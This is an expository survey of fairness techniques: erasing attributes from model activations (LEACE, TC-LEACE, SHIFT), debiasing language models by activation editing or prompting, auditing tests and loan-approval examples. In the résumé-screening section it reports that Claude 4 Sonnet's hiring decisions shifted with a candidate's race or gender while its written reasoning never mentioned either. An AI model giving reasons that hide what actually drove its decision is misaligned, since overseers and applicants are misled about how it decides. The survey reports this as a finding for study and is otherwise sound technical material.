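*LEACE* tests erasing gender from BERT's last layer, using short professional biographies. After the edit, linear probes predicted gender no better than guessing. Accuracy in predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. Retraining the classifier after erasing a variable can therefore undo most of the reduction in the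 gap.

### Traces within each profession

He and colleagues prove a result that probably explains much of this rebound. Suppose the task is to tell nurses from professors, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average edited activations of nurses and professors. If an edit removes gender even among people in the same profession, then male and female nurses both average m₁, and male and female professors both average m₀. With q for the share of nurses in each gender, the overall averages are

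women: q_w m₁ + (1 − q_w) m₀

men: q_m m₁ + (1 − q_m) m₀

LEACE makes these two averages equal, which requires (q_w − q_m)(m₁ − m₀) = 0. If women are more likely than men to be nurses, m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear classifier can no longer separate nurses from professors. An edit that removes gender overall must therefore either destroy the linear information about profession or leave some information about gender within professions.

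The loan example has such traces. After the edit, low and high earners have the same overall average, but among applicants who would repay, low earners average 0.587 and high earners average 0.570.

He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes only the differences within each task label. They were working on privacy for hospitals that share the activations of image models instead of the images. In their main case, the task is to detect a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After ordinary LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the task accuracy that LEACE had lost, and revealed at most slightly more about the tube within each diagnosis than LEACE did. They also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs,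 where TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated.

TC-LEACE deliberately keeps any information about the variable that the task label contains. In the loan example, guessing someone's income from only whether they would repay gives an AUC of 0.68. Choosing between LEACE and TC-LEACE is much like choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds, except that both methods equalise averages instead of approval rates. A lender needs LEACE if it objects to any link between income and its scores, or TC-LEACE if it objects only to income-related differences in scores among people with the same repayment outcome.

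*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another successor, SPLINCE, which erases the variable overall but preserves the activations' covariance with the task. He and colleagues' theorem implies that SPLINCE must leave traces of the variable among examples with the same task label whenever the task and the variable are associated.

### Non-linear traces and later layers

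LEACE protects only against linear probes. A decision tree could still recover everyone's income from the edited payment records, as it could after Yang and Dobbie's suggested subtraction, which is similar. *LEACE* conjectures that no general method can block every non-linear probe without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

Two papers present methods that aim to remove the variable more completely. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that earlier non-linear methods still leak, and presents one that gradually reduces all statistical dependence between the activations and the variable. The method loses less useful information on more capable language models, which seem to keep concepts more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that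 compresses and rebuilds activations, to leave out the variable. The paper reports a better balance between erasure and usefulness than existing methods, including some that use task labels. Its proof of complete erasure assumes conditions on the whole population, so an organisation with a limited sample still has to test the result with strong non-linear probes.

These traces matter because later layers are non-linear and could turn a trace back into a clear direction. *LEACE* therefore edits every layer in order. It edits the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, calculates a new edit there, and so on. If the lender instead fitted every edit to the original network and applied them all at once, the later edits might no longer fit, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

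Researchers tested this "concept scrubbing" by erasing parts of speech from several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older one-step method raised the error to 3.24. Language models need parts of speech to predict text, so these results are weak evidence of how much erasing race or income would increase error. The paper calls for tests on narrower concepts.

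Work on bias from 2025 also edits several layers. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) covers a method that removes a bias direction from the last five layers, and warns that reducing one bias can make others worse. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited every layer. They judged the edit by the model's hiring decisions, which don't show whether later layers rebuilt some of the variable.

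### SHIFT: switching off features that a person can recognise

If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, LEACE cannot help, because the direction for gender is also the direction for profession. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this situation called SHIFT, which relies on a person to recognise which parts of the calculation are about gender.

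First they need parts that a person can interpret. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, so they use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, or "feature", b is a constant, and f is how strongly the feature is present. Only a few of the thousands of features are active at any time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as female pronouns. SHIFT then has four steps:

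1. **Find the influential features.** The method estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero.
2. **Interpret them.** A person looks at the texts that activate each feature most and the words it promotes.
3. **Switch off the irrelevant ones** by setting them to zero, much as earlier methods replaced part of a model with a constant.
4. **Retrain the classifier** on the same data, if necessary, to recover lost accuracy.

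Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often its answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal:

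| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the SHIFT classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Unlike the refitted LEACE classifier, it did not start using gender again, probably because few usable gender features remained. Switching off 55 individual neurons instead gave only 75.5% accuracy, even with gender labels to help choose them.

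SHIFT used no biographies of female professors or male nurses for training, but the researchers interpreted the features using general text, which surely mentions both. This probably matters little for features for pronouns, which anyone would recognise. It could matter more for a lender, since a feature for "mentions night shifts" might reflect low income, unstable work or a hospital job. SHIFT also cannot remove anything left in the autoencoder's error term.

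Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on two larger models from Google. One of their comparison methods, sparse probing, trains a classifier on a small number of autoencoder features:

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
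| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| Sparse probing | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

On Pythia, most of the improvement in accuracy came from switching off features, but on the Gemma models, most of it came from retraining. The unretrained classifier had largely stopped following gender, but it had probably never learned to weigh the evidence about profession properly. SHIFT's advantage over sparse probing almost disappears on the larger model. Yin and colleagues' method, which finds the influential features by regression, gave similar results to SHIFT. It took 107 seconds on the 9-billion-parameter model, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent interpreting features.

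*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT in which a probe for the unwanted variable replaces the human judge. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means switching off the features recovers all the accuracy lost to the unwanted variable, and 0 means it recovers none. The same formula, applied to the figures above, gives SHIFT without retraining a score of 0.86 on Pythia-70M, 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B.

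In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) got similarly low scores from the automated test. With a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.17 after switching off 10 features and 0.35 after switching off 500. Scores sometimes fell as an autoencoder received more training. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders tended to score worse when the test switched off many features. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the test to rank autoencoders. This is a criticism of the benchmark more than of SHIFT, but it means an organisation can't use benchmark scores to choose an autoencoder for SHIFT.

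### Editing activations or giving instructions

Many organisations now ask a general language model to make or recommend decisions. The simplest remedy in this case is to tell the model not to discriminate. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, note that prompting is largely the only option with closed models, because customers can't access their activations. They recommend prompts that also direct the model towards relevant facts. In one version, the user first asks the question with gendered details replaced by neutral labels, then includes the answer when asking the original question. They report that their prompts work better than earlier ones, and they prove that the right instructions remove the influence of a social category entirely, assuming that the prompts have their intended effect inside the model.

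Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that small models often don't respond as intended. They invented profiles of university and job applicants and changed only the name, to suggest that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. Their bias score measures how much decisions on the same profile vary by race, from 0 (no variation) to 50 (the maximum).

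For the edit, they searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions in one layer. They looked for directions where copying one applicant's values into another's activations changed the decision in the same way as swapping the names. They then either replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average across races or removed the subspace altogether. These are the results for Google's Gemma 2B, with changes in the acceptance rate in percentage points:

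| Change | Bias, admissions | Acceptance | Bias, hiring | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| Prompt: do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 20.3 | −20 |
| Prompt: "very important" not to | 5.5 | −52 | 0 | −64 |
| Race averaged | 5.8 | +5 | 5.3 | +2 |
| Race subspace removed | 2.6 | +8 | 0 | −64 |

Both zeros are failures, because the model rejected everyone. Averaging worked best overall but left a good deal of bias. For Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B, it worked in admissions but not in hiring. The edit also transferred poorly. Editing the race subspace found in Gemma for admissions reduced bias in hiring, but averaging over that subspace cut acceptances by 37 points when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists.

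Karvonen and Marks got much better results with larger models. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, along with one of four instructions against bias. In a simple setting, these instructions kept bias close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates reached 12%. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

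Their edit finds a direction u for race and another for gender, based on the difference between the groups' average activations in a separate set of artificial examples. It then applies the following change at every layer and every word:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u, so everyone ends up at the same neutral value. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that just subtracting the component along the difference in averages is identical to LEACE if the activations have an average of zero and are uncorrelated with equal variance. Karvonen and Marks divide the difference by each activation's standard deviation before using it as a direction, so the edited averages may still differ slightly and LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply.

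The edit nevertheless reduced bias to below 2.5% in every test of four open models, and usually to below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using more explicit signals. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, with Gemma-3 12B losing the most. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

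The two studies used different models, tasks and edits, so it isn't clear why the second edit transferred so much better. In both, editing was more reliable than the prompts. Editing also doesn't require knowing which group a model favours, which varies between models. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model favoured White and Asian applicants, but only one of the 14 models audited with paired résumés in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) favoured White-sounding names.

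Newer studies of prompts have also found mixed effects. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts in hiring, and neither consistently reduced bias. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested mortgage decisions on real US applications, varying whether the applicant was placed in a minority neighbourhood. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to disregard neighbourhood demographics cut the gap in refusal rates from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The same type of prompt widened the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 to 4.6 points.

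The prompts also changed the reasons the models gave for refusals. Without an anti-bias prompt, the models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations of model, state and minority group. With a mildly worded prompt, they did so in 35. So even where a prompt narrows the gap in refusals, more of the refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods may get "Other" as the reason, which doesn't help them learn how to qualify.

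## Testing whether the dependence is gone

A classifier can pass one test for dependence on a variable and fail another. The lender can see this by running two tests on five versions of its classifier. In the flip test, the lender scores every applicant twice, once with a high income and once with a low one, keeping the payment record fixed. In the guessing test, it trains a second model to predict each applicant's income from the score alone. An AUC of 0.50 means the predictions are no better than chance.

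| Classifier | Score change when income flips | AUC for guessing income | Approved, high / low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 1.00 | 100% / 50% |
| Refitted without income | 0 | 0.65 | 80% / 50% |
| Income averaged out | 0 | 0.65 | 80% / 50% |
| Score distributions matched | 0.04 or 0.05 on average | 0.50 | 80% / 80% |
| Inputs edited with LEACE | 0.06 | 1.00 | 80% / 100% |

### What the flip and guessing tests can show

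If no score changes in the flip test, the classifier doesn't use income directly. With only a few inputs, the lender can try every combination, which makes the result exact. The lender should record the largest change as well as the average, because increases for some applicants can cancel decreases for others. It also has to flip income for the whole system, including any adjustment made after the model runs. The classifier with matched distributions fails the test because its adjustment uses income to find each applicant's rank.

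The flip test cannot detect proxies, so the refitted classifier passes despite its larger penalty for a missed payment.

If even the best possible model can't guess income from the score better than chance, scores have the same distribution at every income, so approval rates are equal at any threshold. The lender needs a flexible model for this test because a linear one detects no dependence after the LEACE edit, even though each of the four scores occurs at only one income level. Unlike a probe of a network's activations, this test detects only information that reaches the score.

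Passing the guessing test does not show whether an individual's decision depends on the variable. The classifier with matched distributions passes but, as shown earlier, is not counterfactually fair. Failing the test is not always a problem either. A lender that lets income affect decisions through missed payments should expect an AUC of 0.65.

### Testing counterfactual fairness with processed inputs

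Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*, developed a test of counterfactual fairness that uses ordinary records. It accompanies their FLAP method (Fair Learning through Data Preprocessing), which removes the chosen variable's effect from the other inputs in one of two ways:

- **Orthogonalization** subtracts the average for the person's own group from each input and adds the overall average.
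- **Marginal distribution mapping** does to each input what rank matching does to scores.

If the processing works, people with the same processed inputs have the same background factors, whichever group they belong to. The auditor then checks whether decisions still vary with group among such people. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, decisions are counterfactually fair exactly when

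decision ⊥ chosen variable | processed inputs

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same". Orthogonalization requires the background factors to affect the inputs by the same amount in every group. Mapping requires only that they affect the inputs in the same direction in every group, and that continuous inputs have no gaps in their range. Both require that no hidden common cause links the chosen variable to the other inputs or the decision.

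In simulations, the test wrongly flagged fair decisions as unfair about 5% of the time, as intended, and it detected unfair ones more often as the unfairness or the sample grew. Chen and colleagues also tested a fintech company's decisions on 203,656 loan applicants, grouped by sex and by whether they were younger than 28, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that the decisions were fair. For otherwise average applicants, the predicted approval rate ranged from 89.9% for younger men to 94.8% for older women. That difference is more informative than the tiny p-value, since almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample this large. They had to replace their usual test with a logistic regression, in which a curved relationship between inputs and approval can appear as an effect of group.

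One claim is that the mapping also works for inputs with only a few possible values, but the loan example is a counterexample. With missed payments coded as 1 and clean records as 0, a person who never misses payments gets a processed value of 0.55 if their income is high and 0 if it is low, so the processing hasn't removed the effect of income. Orthogonalization gives each combination of income and payment record its own value. No high earner then shares a processed value with a low earner, so the test has nobody to compare and even the original classifier passes. An auditor should first check that people from different groups share processed values.

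### Rewriting texts

A lender that scores letters could run the equivalent of a flip test by changing a part of the letter that should not matter, such as replacing a mention of night shifts with one of office hours, and comparing the predictions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study such "stress tests" in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In one experiment, they used word lists to swap positive and negative adjectives in Amazon reviews.

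A pass shows that those particular changes don't affect the model's decisions. The model may still respond to other clues about income, such as a second home. A failure can also be misleading if the rewrite changes something relevant or produces an odd sentence, so someone should read a sample of the rewritten letters.

Good rewrites are hard to produce automatically. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an auditor can check on unaltered texts, which depend on how the data arose:

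- **The outcome shapes the text**, as a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review. Among texts with the same outcome, scores must be independent of the variable.
- **The text shapes the outcome**, as a product review affects how many readers find it helpful. If a hidden common cause also links the variable to the outcome, scores must be independent of the variable across all texts.

A model that ignores the variable will meet the relevant condition, but a model that meets it may still depend on the variable, because the condition concerns the distribution of scores and not each text. Enforcing the wrong condition can also increase the dependence. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a review was about clothing, a case where the outcome shapes the text. When they pushed its scores towards independence from sentiment across all texts, swapping adjectives changed its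 predictions more than before.

A loan letter fits neither case well, because the applicant writes it before borrowing and the letter does not cause repayment. Rewriting is therefore the better test for the lender.

### When a threshold brings the effect back

In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give an example of a company that hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. If sex is the only information available, the best predictions are 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a threshold of 0.50, the company would hire every man and no women, turning a gap of 2 percentage points into one of 100.

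They measure this change with the "margin complement", which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. On average,

gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in margin complements

After the lender averages out income, high and low earners' scores differ by 6 points, but their approval rates differ by 30 percentage points because the approval threshold widens the gap.

Plecko and Bareinboim split both parts of the gap, the difference in scores and the difference added by the threshold, into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Both parts must be zero along a forbidden route. Along a permitted route, the scores may differ as much as the real outcomes do, but the organisation or its regulator has to decide whether the threshold may add to that difference. On the COMPAS data, Plecko and Bareinboim found a direct effect of race on the risk score but no significant direct effect on reoffending.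 The threshold contributed to the gap along every route.

If two groups have the same average score but different score distributions, applying a threshold can produce decisions that violate demographic parity. Matching the full distributions prevents this. Similarly, counterfactual fairness survives thresholding if each person's score is identical in the actual and counterfactual worlds, but it may fail if the variable's effect on the score is zero only on average. An auditor should therefore test the decisions as well as the scores, at every threshold the organisation might use.

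### What a formal proof can check

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, offer a logical calculus for checking whether a classifier treats a person in a counterfactually fair way. Each statement in it lists the facts about a person, the arrows of the causal graph and the predicted probability of a decision. A check has three steps:

1. **Construct the counterfactual case.** The auditor changes the protected variable, drops every input that it affects and runs the classifier on the rest.
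2. **Prove that it is the right case.** The rules let the auditor cross out the changed value, each input that the variable does not affect, and each arrow that does not lead into the variable. If nothing remains, the case is the correct counterfactual.
3. **Compare the probabilities.** They must be equal, or differ by no more than a chosen amount.

In one example, the classifier gives a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 a 60% chance of a loan. To test the effect of divorce, the auditor leaves out income and experience, because marital status affects both in the assumed graph. The classifier still gives 60%, so the decision passes the test.

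The proof guarantees only that the auditor has applied the graph correctly to this one person, not that the graph is right. Dropping inputs can also change a score by itself. If the lender's classifier replaces an unknown payment record with the average for the applicant's income, dropping a high earner's clean record lowers their score from 0.80 to 0.76, even though their income hasn't changed. A fairer comparison would drop the same inputs from the actual case too.

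### When the causal graph is wrong

A classifier can pass a causal test because the causal graph is wrong. Suppose the lender adopts the rival account mentioned earlier, in which high earners have cleaner records because they are more careful, not because they earn more. This account fits the lender's records equally well. Under its graph, the classifier with income averaged out is counterfactually fair, because a different income would change neither an applicant's record nor their score. But if 30% of people miss payments only when their income is low, as assumed earlier, the same classifier would approve each of them if their income were high and refuse them if it were low.

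Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how much a hidden common cause could matter:

1. **Build a fair predictor** using a graph with no hidden common causes.
2. **Refit the graph with a hidden cause.** They let the unexplained parts of two inputs, such as college grades and admission test scores, have a correlation of p.
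3. **Compute new counterfactuals.** The refitted graph gives each person's inputs under a different value of the protected attribute, and the original predictor scores them.
4. **Measure the unfairness** as the average squared difference between actual and counterfactual predictions.

The auditor repeats this with larger values of p until the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then asks experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible. When there are several inputs, an algorithm searches for the combination of correlations, up to the limit, that produces the most unfairness.

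On law school records, with race as the protected attribute, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, then rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the jump. The pattern was similar in a survey of National Health Service staff in the UK. In both cases, the fair predictor remained less unfair than ordinary models trained with and without race. That comparison is weak, however, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by comparing the ordinary models' actual and counterfactual predictions.

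Besides missing a hidden common cause, experts may disagree about which arrows exist, what the hidden variables are or which routes are unfair. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues therefore require a prediction to change by no more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under every graph on a list. Without this tolerance, a long enough list would allow only a classifier that treats everybody alike. In the loan example, the lender's own graph is already that strict, because a rule based on income and payment record passes only if it gives every applicant the same chance of a loan.

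Russell and colleagues advise against averaging over the causal graphs, because the result may exceed the limit under every graph. An auditor should instead report the worst result and name the graph that produced it.

### When outcomes are known only for some people

Tests such as equalized odds need outcomes for everyone, but lenders and courts see them only for the people they approved or released. *The Fragility of Fairness* found selection problems of this broad kind in 85% of 14 standard fairness datasets.

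Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, got around the problem using data from New York City's bail courts. The courts assign judges to shifts by rotation, so judges who work at the same place and time see similar defendants, but some judges release far more people than others. If one judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among all defendants. No judge does, so the researchers plotted misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

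They used 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges who released 73% of defendants overall. The algorithm they tested was an ensemble of decision trees trained without race and set to recommend the same release rate. The extended trends gave these estimates:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and the algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |

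Dividing the second row by the first shows that the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% of Black defendants who would. Among people who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap was statistically significant only at low release rates, so an auditor who checked only equal opportunity for that group could have missed the gap among those who would.

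Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. That is about three quarters of the total 10.4-point gap in recommended release rates. Other ways of extending the trend gave gaps of 8.0 and 8.6 points.

Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by 1.2 points, so the missing outcomes mattered little here. Missing outcomes could matter much more for a lender that refuses every low-income applicant who has missed a payment, because it would have no repayment trend for that group to extrapolate. The design also cannot correct a biased outcome measure, such as arrests that reflect uneven policing.

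In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), the same researchers trace the gap to individual inputs. For a risk score that adds up weighted inputs,

gap = Σ (difference in the input between groups × its weight in the score)

where each difference compares people with the same potential for misconduct. In a model with 12 inputs, Black defendants' risk scores were 2.5 points higher, or 8%. Earlier felony convictions were among the inputs that contributed.

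Arnold and colleagues then subtracted these differences from the inputs and refitted the model using estimates for all defendants. This removed the gap and reduced squared error by 12.1%, which they call a rare "free lunch". But correcting for the missing outcomes alone reduced error by about 12.5%, so removing the gap increased error slightly.

### Small groups and missing attributes

Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 applicants from A and 30 from B, and happens to observe the true approval rates of 80% and 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 32 points. The gap is not statistically significant, but the auditor hasn't shown that the groups are treated equally. Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis of the COMPAS data to three racial groups because the others were too small, which leaves the effect on everyone else unknown.

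It is better to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and pass the classifier only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. With approval rates near 80%, showing that the gap is no larger than 2 percentage points takes about 3,100 people per group, even if the observed gap is zero.

Often the auditor does not know people's groups and has to guess. Suppose the lender's auditor labels every high earner as A and every low earner as B. The apparent gap in approvals is then 50 points instead of 15, because the guess relies on income, which also drives the decision. Random mistakes shrink the apparent gap instead, to 9 points if the auditor mislabels a random 20% of each group.

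Using probabilities instead of labels can help. A low earner has a 63.6% chance of belonging to B, so the auditor counts that applicant as 0.636 of a person in B and 0.364 in A. This recovers the true gap of 15 points exactly in this example, because group affects decisions only through income. If the lender also discriminated directly against B among people with the same income, the method would not detect that discrimination. The auditor should therefore obtain the real attribute for at least a random sample, perhaps through a voluntary survey, and check whether the people who answer differ from those who don't.

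### A checklist for an auditor

1. **Write down the requirement.** Name the chosen variable, the permitted variables or routes, and the largest acceptable difference before seeing any results.
2. **Get the whole system.** Test the model together with its adjustments and threshold, on cases that nobody used to build them.
3. **Inspect the data.** Count the people in each group, find out how anyone recorded or guessed their attributes, and note whose outcomes are missing.
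4. **Flip the variable.** Record the largest change in score and the share of decisions that change. For texts, use rewrites that a person has checked.
5. **Guess the variable from the scores.** Use a flexible model, and compare the result with what the permitted routes would produce.
6. **Compare the decisions.** Report the gap and its confidence interval at each threshold in use.
7. **Compare similar people.** If the requirement refers to permitted variables or outcomes, repeat the comparison among people who share them, and correct for missing outcomes where possible.
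8. **Vary the causal assumptions.** For a causal requirement, repeat the analysis under rival graphs and with a hidden common cause, and report the worst plausible result.
9. **Give a separate verdict for each test.** Use "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", and state the assumptions behind it.
10. **Test again** whenever the model, the threshold or the mix of applicants changes.

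## Who gains and who loses under the revised rule

A revised classifier can pass all of an auditor's tests for dependence on the chosen variable and still give fewer loans to the group that the lender hoped to help, because those tests don't measure whether applicants gain or lose loans. To see who ends up better or worse off, the lender can compare the revised classifier's decisions with the original's. It can list the kinds of applicant whose decision changes, count them in each group, and check how likely each kind is to repay.

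### Comparing the old and new rules

The loan example has only four kinds of applicant, so the comparison is short:

| Revision | Who gains a loan | Who loses a loan | Change per 100 in A | Change per 100 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income averaged out | Nobody | High earners with a missed payment | −12 | −6 |
| Payment record averaged out | Nobody | Low earners with a clean record | −20 | −35 |
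| Expected counterfactual scores | Low earners with a missed payment | High earners with a missed payment | +20 − 12 = +8 | +35 − 6 = +29 |
| Score distributions matched across incomes | 60% of low earners with a missed payment | High earners with a missed payment | +12 − 12 = 0 | +21 − 6 = +15 |

The next table gives the results for everyone. The profit column is again based on the assumption that the lender earns 0.55 on a repaid loan and loses 0.45 on a default.

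| Classifier | Approved, A / B | Approved among those who would repay, A / B | Approved applicants who repay | Profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% / 65% | 90% / 79% | 66.1% | 100% |
| Income averaged out | 68% / 59% | 79% / 72% | 67.0% | 91% |
| Payment record averaged out | 60% / 30% | 74% / 45% | 76.0% | 91% |
| Expected counterfactual scores | 88% / 94% | 88% / 93% | 55.8% | 64% |
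| Score distributions matched | 80% / 80% | 84% / 85% | 59.4% | 75% |

Averaging out income narrows the gap between the groups, but nobody in B gains a loan and 6 in every 100 lose one.

The repayment rate can also be misleading. It is highest, at 76%, when the lender averages out the payment record, but profit falls by 9% because the lender turns away low earners with a clean record. Half of them would repay, and the lender needs only 45% to repay to break even.

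A real model has too many inputs for a list like this. The lender can instead score a file of past applicants with both versions and describe the people whose scores rise or fall most. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, recommend this procedure to policymakers considering limits on credit information. The researchers predict each borrower's chance of default with and without the information, then use past responses to changes in predicted default to estimate how much more or less each group would borrow.

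### When the deleted fact was good news

Averaging out the payment record doubles the gap between A and B because low earners could get a loan only if they had a clean record. With the record averaged out, every low earner scores 0.427, just below the threshold of 0.45.

The result would reverse if the threshold were 0.40. The lender would still refuse low earners with a missed payment under the original formula, but after averaging out the record it would approve everyone. B would gain 35 loans per 100 applicants and A would gain 20. Hiding a fact therefore tends to help people whose pooled score is above the threshold and hurt those below it. The lender can check which case applies before it hides the fact.

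### How uncertainty affects groups with lower averages

Even if a lender deletes no data, there is a lot it doesn't know about each applicant. Reich (2021) argues in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* that this uncertainty alone puts groups with lower averages at a disadvantage. When a lender knows little about someone, its best prediction stays close to the average for people with similar data. If the data account for the difference between two groups, predictions for each group's members stay close to that group's own average.

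For normally distributed abilities, Reich derives the average prediction for someone in group g with true ability a:

average prediction = (1 − γ) × average ability in g + γ × a

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability within the group that the data explain. Suppose γ is 0.5 and two applicants both have a true ability of 700, but one belongs to a group that averages 700 and the other to a group that averages 600. Their predictions will average 700 for the first applicant and 650 for the second. This happens even if the lender doesn't know anyone's group, because income and debts differ between the groups.

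The lender's original formula has this problem, since it approves 90% of the applicants in A who would repay but only 79% of those in B.

Reich proves that a lender can remove such a disadvantage only if the lower-average group makes up a larger share of approved applicants than of applicants who would repay, or if the predictions are more accurate for that group. The original formula meets neither condition. B makes up 45.2% of the applicants who would repay but only 44.8% of those the lender approves, and approved applicants repay less often in B (62%) than in A (69.5%). Matching score distributions meets the first condition by raising B's share of approvals to 50%.

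Reich prefers to meet the second condition by collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, and tested this on a US household survey. A model used assets, debts and income to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities every month of 2014. At every cut-off, it approved a smaller share of the reliable payers with at most a high school education than of those with more education. Reich then gave the model many more facts about the less educated group, such as family structure and whether they had enough food. This raised the approval rate for reliable payers in that group and left the rate for the other group about the same. Using a separate cut-off for each group also closed the gap, but partly by refusing a larger share of the reliable payers with more education.

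Extra data increased the simulated lender's profit at every assumed cost of default, though Reich did not subtract the cost of collecting it. The benefit was smaller when the lender approved most applicants anyway. The extra data is also sensitive, and some applicants may not want to tell a lender that they have run short of food.

The lender in the running example could ask low earners why they missed a payment. Suppose the answers split these applicants into two equal halves with repayment chances of 0.50 and 0.10. If the lender approved the better half, it would approve 98% of the applicants in A who would repay and 97% of those in B, and its profit would rise by about 4% before the cost of asking. Nobody who had a loan under the original rule would lose it.

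### Chile's deletion of default records

In February 2012, a law forced Chile's credit bureaus to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. It covered anyone whose recorded defaults at the end of 2011 came to less than 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000. Banks could still see defaults at other banks, but no longer those on store cards or utility bills.

Liberman and colleagues trained random forests to predict each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. They then compared borrowers whose predicted risk rose or fell by at least 15% with borrowers whose predicted risk changed less, before and after the law:

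| | Predicted risk rose | Predicted risk fell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2.1 million | 608,000 |
| Average change in predicted risk | +22% | −29% |
| Change in new borrowing | −6.4% | +11.8% |
| Total change over six months | About −30 billion pesos | About +10 billion pesos |

Combined borrowing by people with and without defaults on record fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million. Borrowing by those with defaults rose by 46% relative to those without, but that figure alone would have hidden the overall loss because it combines gains for the first group with losses for the second.

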